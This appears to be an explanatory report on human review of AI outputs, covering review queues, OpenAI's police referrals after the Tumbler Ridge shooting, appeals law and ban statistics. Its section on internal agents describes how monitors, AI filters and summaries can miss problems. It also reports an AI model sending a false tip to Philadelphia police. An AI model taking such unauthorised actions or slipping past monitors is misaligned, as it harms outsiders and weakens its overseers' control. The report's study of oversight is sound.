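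The order of review should depend on urgency as well as the probability of error. An answer that may encourage someone to take an overdose tonight should come before a more likely mistake about a tax form due in six months. Reviewers should also consider whether they can fix the problem. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by the probability of error multiplied by how fixable and how serious the error is, divided by the cost of review.

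A test of the new ranking used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone found about as many wrong answers, but only about 43 of those had a clear correction in the source documents, compared with 102 under the new ranking. However, the new ranking left more severe errors unreviewed, and in one run it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. An organisation that uses such a ranking should reserve some reviews for errors that are serious but hard to fix, because reviewers may be able to withdraw an answer they cannot correct.

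Low-priority items can wait indefinitely in a busy queue, so each category needs a time limit. After the limit, the item can move up the queue or go to another team. If the organisation is holding back the output until it is reviewed, it also needs a default action for when time runs out. Releasing the output automatically would keep the service running, but outputs would go out unread whenever the team was overloaded.

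### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that this will become a general problem. Review is meaningful only if reviewers have the time each item needs. When they don't, institutions usually keep approving items but spend less time on each, and review becomes nominal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that repeated approval requests can make reviewers respond reflexively.

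Naito argues that AI-assisted work can grow by a percentage each year, while hiring usually adds a roughly constant number of people. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by 11.4 years. The growth rates are assumptions. The argument covers fields such as patents, courts and academic peer review, where anyone can submit material, errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, and a person or organisation remains accountable.

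*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company after its technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

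Human review became lighter, as expected from Naito's argument, but the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems, so the harm from lighter review may not have appeared yet.

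One reply to Naito is to make flags more accurate. If a better detector cut the false alarm rate in the running example from 1% to 0.2% without lowering recall, reviewers would get 360 flags a day instead of 1,158. At 30% annual growth, the daily count would return to 1,158 in about four and a half years.

Another option is to have an AI check the flags first. Suppose it clears 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly clears 5% of the real errors. Reviewers would then get about 252 flags, or under 13 hours of work, and overall recall would fall from 80% to 76%. Naito objects that people must verify the AI checker too. That is true, but they can estimate its error rate from a random sample of the items it clears, and the sample does not have to grow with the volume. The sample will not catch most individual mistakes, so this reply to Naito is weakest where an accountable person must approve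 every decision.

The choice of checker also matters. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested AI judges that accept a verdict when confident and escalate it when unsure. On a difficult benchmark, GPT-4.1 was wrong in 22% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, while GPT-5.2 was wrong in 2%. Good human labels can also greatly reduce later review. In a simulation with GPT-6 as the second reviewer, using 384 labelled examples instead of 96 to set the escalation threshold reduced the typical escalation rate from 32% to 13% and the error rate from 5.2% to 2.9%.

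Naito prefers to limit the number of submissions, because better flags and AI checks reduce the workload but do not stop it growing. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. Naito proposes similar limits tied to verified identities, a cap on reviewers' hours, and longer waits for unusually long or complex submissions. In simulations, these proposals together delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The advantage disappeared in most simulations if people learned to evade the complexity measure within about six years.

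Such limits make people with legitimate work wait. They are easier to justify for a company deploying its own AI system than for a court, because the company chooses how quickly to expand. Recidiviz, for example, set weekly limits on meeting summaries.

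## What AI companies do with flagged conversations

Many flags on consumer chatbots concern the user, whereas a reviewer checks a flagged letter or prescription for the AI's mistakes. The reviewer has to judge whether someone who has written about violence might carry it out, and the options include closing the account and telling the police. OpenAI has described how it makes these decisions in several public statements since August 2025. In June 2025, it banned a user without telling the police. That user killed eight people the following February, and OpenAI's decision led to lawsuits.

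### From flag to referral at OpenAI

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026. The company scans what users write and how they behave, using tools that include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged item along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. Context matters because a question about a past school shooting could come from a historian, a frightened parent or someone planning another shooting.

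The possible outcomes are:

- Dismissal: the reviewer closes the flag or gives it low priority because the risk is low or the user broke no rule.
- Closer review: staff investigate the case in depth and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
- A ban: OpenAI disables the account, and may ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.
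- Referral: OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI bans users who break its rules but refers them to law enforcement only if somebody is in danger. Most bans for violence therefore do not lead to a referral. The company did not disclose its structured criteria, the number of flags or the share that reviewers dismiss, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of its detectors.

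Warning signs can also build up over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, model-written notes that carry serious safety concerns from one chat into later ones. In tests involving threats to others across several chats, the notes and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52%. OpenAI presented the notes as a way to make ChatGPT's replies more careful, not as evidence for reviewers. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which may be good enough for a more cautious reply but is a weak basis for deciding whether to call the police.

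### Threats to others and self-harm

What happens to a flagged conversation depends on who is in danger. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others, and that the company may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". ChatGPT directs those users to crisis lines.

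There is a reasonable case for the distinction. The target of a planned attack does not know about the conversation, so they cannot take precautions. A suicidal user is both the person at risk and the one whose privacy is at stake, and may stop confiding in anyone if they expect a police visit. But suicide can be just as imminent as an attack, and a crisis line helps only people who contact it.

OpenAI has since added routes that do not involve the police. If its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, it may alert the parent, sharing only what the parent needs to know to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026, it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. As an exception for teenagers, the company said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to a teenager's life if it could not reach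 a parent, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The April statement mentions police referral only for harm to others, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still rules out referral for suicidal adults.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

DW reported that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then six people at a local secondary school, and then herself.

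In June 2025, eight months before a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for referral and banned the account. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports the same sequence of events. AJC (2026) reported that the threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the attack.

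OpenAI confirmed most of this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, who had summoned its officials to Ottawa. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that people had reviewed the account for rule-breaking and for possible referral but had not found "credible and imminent planning".

Accounts differ on how far the staff agreed. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Israel National News, reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Some employees urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Its complaint makes a similar allegation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), and relies partly on the Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers. More than 30 survivors and relatives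 of victims have also sued. OpenAI has maintained that the case did not meet its threshold. Both accounts could be true, since reviewers can believe a user is dangerous even when a written rule excludes the case.

The problem in June was the referral rule, because a requirement for imminent planning works poorly when someone moves slowly towards violence. Eight months passed between the flag and the attack, so there may have been no imminent plan to find then. Better detection would not have changed the decision, because the detectors had already flagged the account and people had read it.

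The ban did not work either. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Banning a user without telling anyone is risky because the company has judged the person too dangerous to keep as a customer, but unless it recognises them when they return, its reviewers no longer see whether they are becoming more dangerous. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack, but it would have given the police eight months to look into the threat.

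### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". O'Leary wrote that the company's newer rules would lead it to refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. The table shows the main changes up to the statement of 30 October 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises.

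| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| In the months before the February 2026 letter | Experts help assess difficult cases, and a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer them |
| February 2026 | OpenAI promises direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its detectors' thresholds |
| April 2026 | OpenAI states that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others; in August 2025 it had written that it "may" refer them |
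| October 2026 | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that fixate on violence, that it may pause an account after several such chats, and that it will publish a safety report every six months |

O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the attack. She did not mention rechecking older bans against the looser criteria, a step that might have brought the June account back to reviewers in time. An organisation that lowers its threshold for referral should also apply the new threshold to recent past cases, especially when there are few enough for people to reread.

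The October measures let software intervene earlier, without waiting for a reviewer. But if the software ends a chat, ChatGPT can no longer try to calm the person down.

Canadian governments want more control over these decisions. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that the province asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. The proposed federal Digital Safety Act would require companies to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Disclosure would at least let people debate the criteria before another attack. JURIST also reports that it is uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to report under existing law.

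### When to tell the police

The case for referring more users to the police is that a missed attack can kill many people, while the police can investigate a false alarm and close it. The police also have information that a chatbot company lacks, such as criminal records, gun licences and earlier calls to the same address, but they rarely know to ask the company about a user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. The company made more than 200 referrals of its own between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

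The main argument against referring more users to the police is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose reviewers closely examine 50,000 users a year, 20 of whom will attack someone. A strict rule refers 15 of those 20, along with 1% of the others. The police receive 515 reports, about 3% of which concern a future attacker. A looser rule refers 18 of the 20 and 5% of the others, so the police receive 2,517 reports, about 0.7% of which concern a future attacker. The looser rule identifies three more attackers but adds about 2,000 reports on people who would not have attacked anyone. These numbers are invented, but any rule for predicting a rare act has the same difficulty. Some of those 2,000 reports could still be useful, because a threat can be a crime in itself and the person may need help.

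The value of the extra reports depends largely on what the police do with them. A visit that ends in a conversation is justified if it prevents a shooting, but police sometimes go further. As evidence that its referrals work, OpenAI linked to a report on a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The accusation was that for two months he had talked to ChatGPT about planning to kill his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian government. Police held the man for 54 days, and he left custody with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators lacked some of the context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to read. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, because it matters whether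 a violent idea came from the user or the model.

Privacy is the other concern. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many people were furious in 2025 to learn that OpenAI scanned chats and might call the police. If users expect to be reported, some will avoid the subject or move to a service that doesn't monitor them, and then nobody will see the warning signs. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, Geist (2026) opposed using Canada's earlier online harms bill to regulate AI chatbots after ministers began to consider making companies report more from private chats. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). But she told paNOW that a narrow law could protect users' privacy and still require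 companies to report serious safety concerns.

US law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. That duty is easier to define because possessing the material is itself a crime, whereas a reviewer reading a violent conversation has to infer whether it is fiction, anger or a plan. Laidlaw's narrow duty therefore seems the better model, provided it isn't limited to imminent threats. A rule could require a report when a user shows serious intent to harm others, even with no date or named target, and exclude fiction and general anger.

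OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals does not show whether its current rule is too strict or too loose. Rijo points out that the company did not break the number down by country or type of threat, compare it with an earlier quarter, or state how many referrals led to arrests. The first six-monthly report is due in early 2027. The most useful figures would be the number of users whom reviewers examined closely and the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat.

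Anthropic appears to have published less than OpenAI about when it calls the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, counts two Claude conversations that the company voluntarily reported within six weeks, one involving an alleged threat to its chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report. OpenAI's written threshold proved inadequate in the Tumbler Ridge case, but ministers and journalists could compare the company's decision with it and press for a better one. Companies can publish much more than a one-sentence threshold, as Facebook did with its reviewers' guidelines.

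### Reviewing agents inside AI companies

AI companies also review transcripts from agents they use internally to write code and run experiments. Detectors, which the companies call monitors, flag behaviour that looks harmful or unauthorised. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

Pistillo and colleagues took their figures for Anthropic from the company's August 2026 risk report and its post on measuring the pace of AI development. People read 50 of the 100,000 flags raised each week, or one in 2,000. At the company's flagging rate, 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts, so people read at most one in every million transcripts. That last figure is an inference, because Anthropic does not publish the total, and it covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

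Pistillo and colleagues estimate that OpenAI escalates 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding runs for review. This is also an inference, from a post that OpenAI published in March 2026. The share is at least ten times Anthropic's, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI counts coding runs and Anthropic counts transcripts, which may differ in length.

People can get from 100,000 flags to 50 because other AI models first filter out the flags that look harmless and summarise long transcripts. People then choose from what remains. Without this first pass, reading every flag would take about 170 people reading six hours a day, even at three minutes per flag, and a long agent transcript could take far longer.

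A real problem gets through this process only if the monitor flags it, the filter keeps it, and the summary includes the detail that matters. The models that check the agents can share the agents' blind spots, so mistakes at these steps may not be independent. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review. Checking a random sample of 300 cleared flags would take six times as much reading as people now do in a week. Even if the sample contained no real problems, there could still be up to about 1,000 missed problems a week, by the rule of three.

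Pistillo and colleagues propose that staff plant known flaws among the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Airport security in the United States similarly projects images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested monitors at both companies this way, but neither company has published such a test of its human reviewers. The test would probably make reviewers look somewhat better than they are, because they pay more attention when they suspect a test.

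Speed also matters because an agent can keep acting while its flag awaits review. Anthropic reported that reviews almost always happen within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. OpenAI reported that, in a September 2026 incident, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the company didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. A quick review is of limited use if the reviewer can't stop the agent promptly or doesn't realise that they should.

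Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a serious incident could overwhelm reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need about two years to clear 5,000 flags. This estimate overstates the problem somewhat, because people may be able to read more than the 50 they currently do, and many of the flags might come from the same fault. The warning still supports giving reviewers the power to pause a whole group of agents without reading every transcript first.

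### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But a false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police could have discounted this one sooner if they had known where it came from.

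According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's usual limit for reviewing flagged transcripts is a week, so either the routine review missed the tip or much of the delay came after someone had noticed it. The remedy for missed incidents is better monitors and random checks of unflagged transcripts, while the remedy for slow reporting is a deadline for telling outsiders when an agent has affected them.

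Anthropic described the overall impact of the unintended actions as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For agents under test, suspending access is a more dependable safeguard than faster review, because a reviewer who reads the transcript within minutes still cannot take back a message the agent has already sent.

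## Appeals by users

In an appeal, the affected person chooses what reviewers read, whereas the organisation chooses in pre-launch review, random sampling and flagging. That person often knows things that are not in the file, such as that a violent message was dialogue for a novel, or that a debt on their credit record belongs to someone else. Appeals are therefore a good way to correct individual mistakes, but a poor measure of how common mistakes are, because most people never appeal and those who do are not a random sample.

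### How an appeal works

An appeal starts with a notice that tells the person what the organisation decided and why. Someone who learns only that they broke the rules cannot tell whether the organisation objected to a message, a payment or the country they logged in from, so they have nothing specific to answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may notify you with details and reasons", which does not oblige it to do so.

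Anthropic asks banned Claude users to appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service, and warns that it may act against people who misuse the process, for example by filing plainly unfounded complaints.

The next step is a fresh review of the case, ideally by someone who did not make the first decision and has no reason to defend it. The rules for Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover many older Americans, require a person who took no part in the original denial to reconsider it. If the dispute is about medical necessity, that person must be a physician with suitable expertise. The AI companies promise much less. OpenAI writes that it "may reassess" a case, and Anthropic writes that its Safeguards team "can further investigate". On the pages quoted here, neither company guarantees that a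 person will read the appeal or that it will go to a new reviewer.

The reviewer upholds or reverses the decision, and the organisation should explain the result. If the appeal succeeds, the organisation also has to remedy the harm the decision caused. Restoring an account is easy, but it does not make up for weeks without access to work stored there. Anthropic reduces that loss by letting banned users export their data and delete their accounts without contacting the company, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation.

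A person who loses an appeal may be able to go to an outside body, such as a regulator, court or independent reviewer. Medicare Advantage insurers that uphold any part of a denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, which helps patients who are too ill or discouraged to file a second time.

### Bans, decisions and bad answers

An appeal against an AI-made decision about a person is different because the output itself is in dispute. If software rejects a loan application, for example, the reviewer needs to check the applicant's income and debts, correct any errors in the data and judge the application again. Rerunning the software on the same data would produce the same rejection. Some services let people ask for a human before there is a decision to appeal, as patients can in Utah's prescription pilot.

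Chatbot users can seldom formally appeal a bad answer. They can mark it as unhelpful or report it, and the company may use that feedback to improve the model, but normally nobody rules on whether the answer was wrong. This is partly reasonable because an answer has no official force and users can ignore it or ask again, though users who do not know that the answer is wrong will do neither.

People harmed by a bad answer usually have to challenge its consequences. Someone who pays too little tax after following a chatbot's advice can contest the penalty, although Which? doubted that a mistake by GOV.UK Chat would be enough to overturn one. A passenger won in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded him about C$650 in damages.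 Such challenges work best when the business that runs the chatbot also owes the user something, such as a refund.

### Legal rights to human review

The table shows the main rights as of December 2026. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is its main privacy law.

| Law | What people can challenge | Must a person review it? | Start date |
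| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSA, Article 20 | Online platforms' decisions on content and accounts | Yes, at least as a supervisor | In force |
| DSA, Article 21 | The same decisions, before an independent body | The body's experts decide, but cannot bind the platform | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by software | Yes, on request, in most permitted cases | In force |
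| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | No, it gives a right to an explanation | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions made solely by software | Yes, on request | In force |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Adverse decisions that software materially influenced | Yes, if commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
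| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions made without human involvement | Yes, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | 1 January 2027 |

Under Article 20 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, platforms must give complainants a reasoned decision and tell them about options for redress outside the platform. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Platforms can still automate most of the work. For example, a platform could have an AI draft every decision and a person approve it, but whether that complied would depend on how closely the person supervised.

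The DSA does not clearly cover every chatbot ban. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law. A European user banned by software alone might also rely on the GDPR, but would have to show that losing the account affected them about as much as a legal decision would. Someone who runs a business through the account could show this more easily than a casual user.

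#### When a person is already involved

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In February 2026, a 2025 law replaced the UK's version of the article. The new version permits most such decisions without a special justification but keeps the right to human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

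The word "solely" weakens both laws. If an employee approves the software's recommendation, the organisation can argue that a person made the decision and that there is no right to another review. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The UK law similarly requires the human involvement to be meaningful, but an outsider will find it hard to prove that an employee approved a case without thinking.

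In California, a person counts as involved in an automated decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If nobody meets this test, the business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human. There are exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions tools. The rules also leave out most smaller businesses, because they cover a company only if it has revenue of at least roughly $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

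The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has no size limit and applies even when a person makes the final decision, if software materially influenced it. It also defines "meaningful human review" in unusual detail. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision. They must also consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output". If a tenant is rejected, for example, the reviewer should look at the payslips and references, not just the tenant's score.

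The Colorado law also has large gaps. It excludes content moderation, so it gives users banned from a chatbot no right to a review. It excludes tools that only summarise information for a person, even though a wrong summary can lead to a wrong decision. It also excludes most general chatbots, as long as nobody markets or intends them for decisions about people and their terms of use forbid that use. An employer who used one to rank job applicants probably could not rely on that exclusion.

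The biggest uncertainty is what "commercially reasonable" means. A company that rejects a million applications a year would have to reread only those whose applicants asked, but it could still argue that this costs too much. Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that Colorado's August 2026 draft rules list factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable and presume that companies owe a review after some adverse outcomes. Where feasible, the reviewer would also have to be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the software.

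In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to give businesses at least twelve months between the final rules and their first obligations. The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The request is understandable, because the rules were still in draft at the end of October, two months before the law takes effect, and companies have to train reviewers. But a year's delay would leave people who lose a job or a home in the meantime without the right.

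Even after January, they will depend on the state to enforce it, because only the attorney general can bring a case under the law (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation first.

#### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies. The article does not entitle anyone to a new decision, but the explanation can help people appeal under another law because they then know what to dispute.

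It is not entirely clear when the right begins. Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026, along with most of the AI Act, and the amendments that came into force in July did not change it. But the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers, such as hiring and credit. Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems and therefore does not have to explain its decisions.

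Some people may wait longer, because the AI Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86, but the GDPR could still require it to.

### Anthropic's ban figures

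Anthropic has published figures for bans, appeals and reversals for every half-year since July 2024. The first three columns come from Anthropic (2025) for late 2024, Anthropic (2025) for early 2025, Anthropic (2026) for late 2025 and Anthropic (2026) for early 2026. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

| | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate | Overturned as a share of all bans |
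| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, so the share of bans that users appealed stayed at about 3.5%. Reversals rose 25-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%.

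Anthropic gives no reason for the increase. It may have lowered its detection thresholds and caught more innocent users, or it may have banned many people under one faulty rule and later restored them together. Its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. Some of the reversals may also come from appeals made in 2025, since the company does not say whether it counts each reversal in the period when the user appealed.

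A change in what the company counts as a violation is a less likely explanation. The page for early 2025 mentions only breaches of the Usage Policy, while later pages add the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. But the page for late 2025 already included the longer list, and the overturn rate for that period was still 3.3%.

The company restored 42,000 accounts in six months, compared with 4,200 in the previous eighteen months. A breakdown of the bans and reversals by type of violation would show whether the problem was general or came from one rule.

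### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Users who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal a ban, so a 10.6% overturn rate does not mean that 10.6% of all bans were wrong.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and its appeal reviewers never make a mistake. The table shows how the overturn rate changes as appealing becomes easier or harder.

| | Wrong decisions appealed | Correct decisions appealed | Total appeals | Overturn rate |
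| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appealing takes one click | 120 (60%) | 1,960 (20%) | 2,080 | 6% |
| Appealing takes a form | 60 (30%) | 98 (1%) | 158 | 38% |
| Appealing takes a long form and documents | 20 (10%) | 10 (0.1%) | 30 | 67% |

The error rate is 2% in all three cases, but the company with the highest overturn rate leaves 180 of its 200 mistakes uncorrected. A regulator who judged companies by their overturn rates alone would reward the one where appealing is so easy that many users appeal correct decisions. A company could also lower its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals.

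#### How many of Anthropic's bans were wrong?

The published figures can still give a minimum for the number of wrongful bans. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 (0.37%) of the 11.4 million bans in early 2026 were wrong. This minimum could be slightly too high, because reviewers sometimes reverse a justified ban to give the user a second chance.

The maximum depends on the people who did not appeal. Without any assumption about them, almost all of the other 11 million bans could have been wrong, which is possible but not plausible. A more useful calculation is:

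wrongful bans = bans overturned ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans if all their appeals succeed | If half succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 42,000 (0.4%) | 84,000 (0.7%) |
| 50% | 84,000 (0.7%) | 168,000 (1.5%) |
| 10% | 420,000 (3.7%) | 840,000 (7.4%) |
| 3.5%, the same as all banned users | 1.2 million (10.6%) | 2.4 million (21%) |

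If wrongly banned users are at least as likely to appeal as everyone else, and reviewers recognise every mistake, the share of wrongful bans lies between 0.4% and 10.6%. The first assumption is reasonable but not certain, because a wrongly banned user with a free account may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, while a spammer with hundreds of banned accounts may appeal against every ban. The second is probably too generous, since reviewers make mistakes and some appeals may still have been pending.

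Anthropic could narrow this range by having people recheck a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If they rechecked 1,000 and found 20 wrong, the 95% Wilson interval would be 1.3% to 3.1%, or about 140,000 to 340,000 wrongful bans among the 11 million without an appeal. This would take far less work than reviewing nearly 400,000 appeals, and it would also help people who had never appealed.

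### Denials of medical care

Medicare Advantage shows how much the overturn rate and the error rate can differ. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that insurers made about 53 million of these decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but about 81% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

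Appeals overturned about 9% of all denials. If the denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 81% of all denials would be wrong, but the unappealed denials were probably wrong less often. The appeal figures alone therefore leave a very wide range for the share of wrong denials.

A random sample gives a better estimate of how often denials are wrong. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of 250 denied requests from one week in June 2019. Expert reviewers found that insurers should have approved 13% of them because they met Medicare's coverage rules. The years differ, but 13% is far below the overturn rate. Apart from selection, a likely reason is that doctors often send missing documents with an appeal, so an insurer can be right to deny a request at first and still be right to approve it on appeal.

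KFF's figures do not separate denials that involved AI from those that did not. Staff following written rules issue many denials, so the 81% does not measure AI errors. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, concerns a specific tool, nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs alleged that the tool had an error rate of 90% because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, reversals would confirm errors in about 0.18% of denials, and the error rate among the rest would be unknown. UnitedHealth has denied that the tool makes coverage decisions.

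The low appeal rate is worrying in itself. Instead of appealing, a patient who needs treatment soon may pay for it, accept something cheaper or go without. If denials save the insurer money and few patients appeal, the insurer has little reason to make better decisions the first time, even though it loses four out of five appeals.

### Appeals Centre Europe

Social media users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but no AI chatbots. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and its experts check whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith but do not have to follow the decision.

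Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report*. It had made 10,285 decisions by the end of that period, taking 65 days on average.

| Result | Decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
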